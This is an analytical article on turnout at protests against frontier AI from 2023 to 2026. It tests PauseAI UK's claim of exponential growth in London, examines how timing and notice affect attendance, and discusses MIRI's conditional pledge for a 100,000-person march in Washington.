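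Protests against frontier AI spread from about seven cities in October 2023 to 14 places the following May, a planned 18 in February 2025 and around 50 in October 2026. The size of individual protests did not follow the same trend. The October 2026 walkout covered the most places but drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco.

Fifty places is still far fewer than the 142 rallies against data centres in July. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) described those rallies as the movement's first nationwide effort.

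Sign-ups are the easiest of the three to collect but the hardest to interpret. About 100 people signed up for the DeepMind protest in June 2025, and 60 to 75 probably came. When PauseAI UK wrote a fundraising appeal in spring 2026, Miller thought about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 turned up fairly reliably when asked. The "tens of thousands" who Foot says signed up in September are a very different kind of supporter from these volunteers.

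### Has London grown exponentially?

In that appeal, PauseAI UK claimed "(very) roughly exponential growth", with attendance doubling about every seven months. Miller told Foot in September that the group had followed "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI".

The claim is easy to test roughly. Going from 2 people to 60 is a thirtyfold increase, or nearly five doublings, since five doublings would make it 32 times. Dividing the months by the number of doublings gives the doubling time:

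- From 2 people in May 2023 to 60 in June 2025, turnout doubled 4.9 times in about 25 months, or once every 5.2 months.
- From 60 in June 2025 to 300 in February 2026, it doubled 2.3 times in eight months, or once every 3.4 months.
- Over the whole period, it doubled 7.2 times in 33 months, or once every 4.6 months.

These figures imply faster growth than Miller claimed, but they depend heavily on starting with that first picket of two. If you start five days later with the half dozen people at UCL, the doubling time over the whole period rises to 5.9 months. A commenter on the appeal read Miller's data as starting with about 20 people in November 2023. Starting there gives a doubling time of 7.1 months, which may be where Miller got his figure of seven months.

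The other problem is how many of the coalition's marchers in February 2026 to count as PauseAI's. The commenter counted only half, or 150. This raises the doubling time to 9.6 months if the starting figure is 20, but only to 5.3 months if it is 2. Adding two people to Miller and Alistair Stewart's 2023 protest would change the result exactly as much as removing 150 from the 2026 march, because either change halves the ratio between the two turnouts.

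The commenter's version of the series was 20, 20, 40 and 150, which does not look much like exponential growth. The 40 for June 2025 is puzzling, because the same person had just put that turnout at about 75. If it was 75, PauseAI's contingent doubled in the eight months to February 2026.

Miller replied that the comments were "basically valid" and that he had not meant the seven months as a precise number. He also countered, reasonably, that the sign-up page for the February march, which was PauseAI's alone, had 227 names, compared with about 100 the previous June. That is a doubling time of just under seven months without help from Pull the Plug, though it is based on two figures and counts people who planned to attend.

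If London turnout had doubled every seven months to reach 300, about 36 people would have protested outside the ministry in May 2024 and about 135 outside DeepMind in June 2025. The actual crowds were roughly half that size, so turnout stayed low for longer than steady doubling would predict and then jumped. With so few data points, this pattern could reflect exponential growth or a small group finding a partner.

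PauseAI UK's theory is that turnout should grow exponentially because each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and as AI improves exponentially, more and more people get enough. This may be true of worry, but turnout also depends on organisers, and Miller says it is "always strongly correlated" with the work that goes into a protest. Turnout rose soon after he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK, so his extra work may partly explain the growth.

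PauseAI UK had aimed to at least double February's turnout at its next big protest, in November 2026. If turnout doubled every seven months, about 710 people would have attended on 21 November, and if it doubled every 4.6 months, about 1,100 would have. Reporters would probably have written "more than a thousand" if they had seen that many, so the faster rate looks wrong. They wrote "hundreds", which is consistent with 710 people but also with no growth since February.

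### What brought people out

Summits prompted protests in many cities, but few people attended each one. The highest estimate for any one city is 30 to 40 people, in San Francisco before the Bletchley summit, and about 20 came in London before the Seoul summit. A protest over OpenAI's change to its military policy drew "dozens", and one over Google's late safety report drew 60 to 75, some of whom were already in London for PauseAI's training event. The Brussels protest of February 2026 also benefited from having people already in the city. Turnout was much higher when coalitions and campaigns simply picked a date and invited people.

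They also picked Saturdays, the day of every protest in the table that clearly drew more than 100 people. A group that reacts to a summit, a conference or a company's announcement often can't choose its date, and if the date falls on a weekday, it loses people who have to be at work.

The effect of the day of the week on turnout is hard to separate from other factors. Stop the AI Race's marches of July and September come closest to a fair comparison, because the same campaign went to OpenAI and Anthropic in the same city, ten weeks apart. The July march began at noon on a Saturday, and four days beforehand Trazzi was already expecting about 200 people from 13 groups. The September march was scheduled for 9 am on a Thursday, and he advertised it as a "rapid-response" protest. His notice mentioned Dario Amodei's call to slow down, which had appeared on 12 September, so people had five days'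 warning at most.

The July march had more partners than the March one and was probably bigger, but the number of people who came because they feared extinction may not have grown. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Trazzi's July notice, described the participants as about half AI safety people and half "random anti-data-center-type groups". If he was right, between 100 and 200 of the July marchers came from AI safety circles. The March crowd was much more uniform and totaled 150 to 200.

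### Why did so few people come in September and October?

Alarming news did not reliably draw large crowds. Two dozen people marched in San Francisco in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Short notice could explain the low turnout at that march, but not at the October walkout, which Irreplaceable had advertised for weeks. Its list of partners had grown from 18 organisations to 22, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, the local campaign, spoke at the rally. About two dozen people came again, or roughly one for each partner. A national organisation can be listed as a partner without sending anyone, and the walkout was competing with some 50 other protests for the same organisers' attention.

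Both rallies took place on working days. That helps to explain why they stayed small while PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply, since people can sign up in a minute at any time of day. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because about 90 people reportedly gathered outside Anthropic on a Thursday in November.

The November march in London, which followed alarming news and fell on a convenient day, drew hundreds. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher quoted by Yeni Şafak, said experts were warning that superintelligence could arrive within one or two years. Such news probably brings out more marchers when the march is on a Saturday and people have enough notice, but the counts are too vague to estimate how many.

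### A march that needs 100,000 people

One campaign has tried to avoid a small turnout by planning to march only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. It grew out of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People can pledge on the book's website to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page says that marches are powerful when large but "can send the wrong message if they're small". If enough people pledge, the organisers would try to give at least a month's notice.

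Low turnout is a problem for marches in Washington. PauseAI DC planned speeches and a permitted walk from the Capitol to the State Department for its *DC March for an AI Treaty*. The event's sign-up page lists seven people as having gone.

Someone in Ohio might travel to join a march of 100,000 people but not a march of six. If everyone who feels that way stays home, the march is tiny, even though enough people wanted a big one. A conditional pledge lets them all commit without risking a wasted trip, because it takes effect only once enough people have pledged. The conditional pause Trazzi wants from AI companies works the same way.

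The page's designer, who posts as Raemon, explained the reasoning in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, when the count was 711. He hoped to get it over 1,000. He thought people would then begin to believe the march might happen, and the count might snowball.

By the end of May 2026, the latest count available, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had asked for updates. If the count of 711 dates from about February, as the comments suggest, the campaign was gaining around 100 pledges a month. At that rate it would take roughly 80 more years to reach its target. The summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation may well have increased the rate since then, and MIRI was still asking people to pledge in August.

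Some readers told Raemon to start with 10,000 people, or to hold the march in San Francisco, where many more of the likely marchers live. One pointed to the Moscow protests of 2011, where a big first rally encouraged more people to come to the second. Raemon answered that the first Moscow rally had at least 50,000 people. He thought a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, since either would mean recruiting far beyond AI safety circles. He also thought it was easier to ask people to make one great effort than to keep asking. He wanted the march in Washington because its message was for the politicians there.

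Other objections are more practical. One reader expected to be free on fewer than half of all possible dates, even with a month's notice. If people who pledged turned up at the same rate as people who signed up for the DeepMind protest, 100,000 pledges would produce 60,000 to 75,000 marchers. The actual number would probably be lower, because the DeepMind protest was at King's Cross, which most Londoners could reach by Tube.

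The pledge's high threshold also keeps potential marchers at home. By May, 1,056 people had pledged, more than three times the crowd at the biggest London march. They live in different places and many would not have travelled for a march of a thousand, but if even half of them had, it would probably have been the largest protest against frontier AI so far. Meanwhile, PauseAI keeps holding small protests and using each one to recruit for the next.
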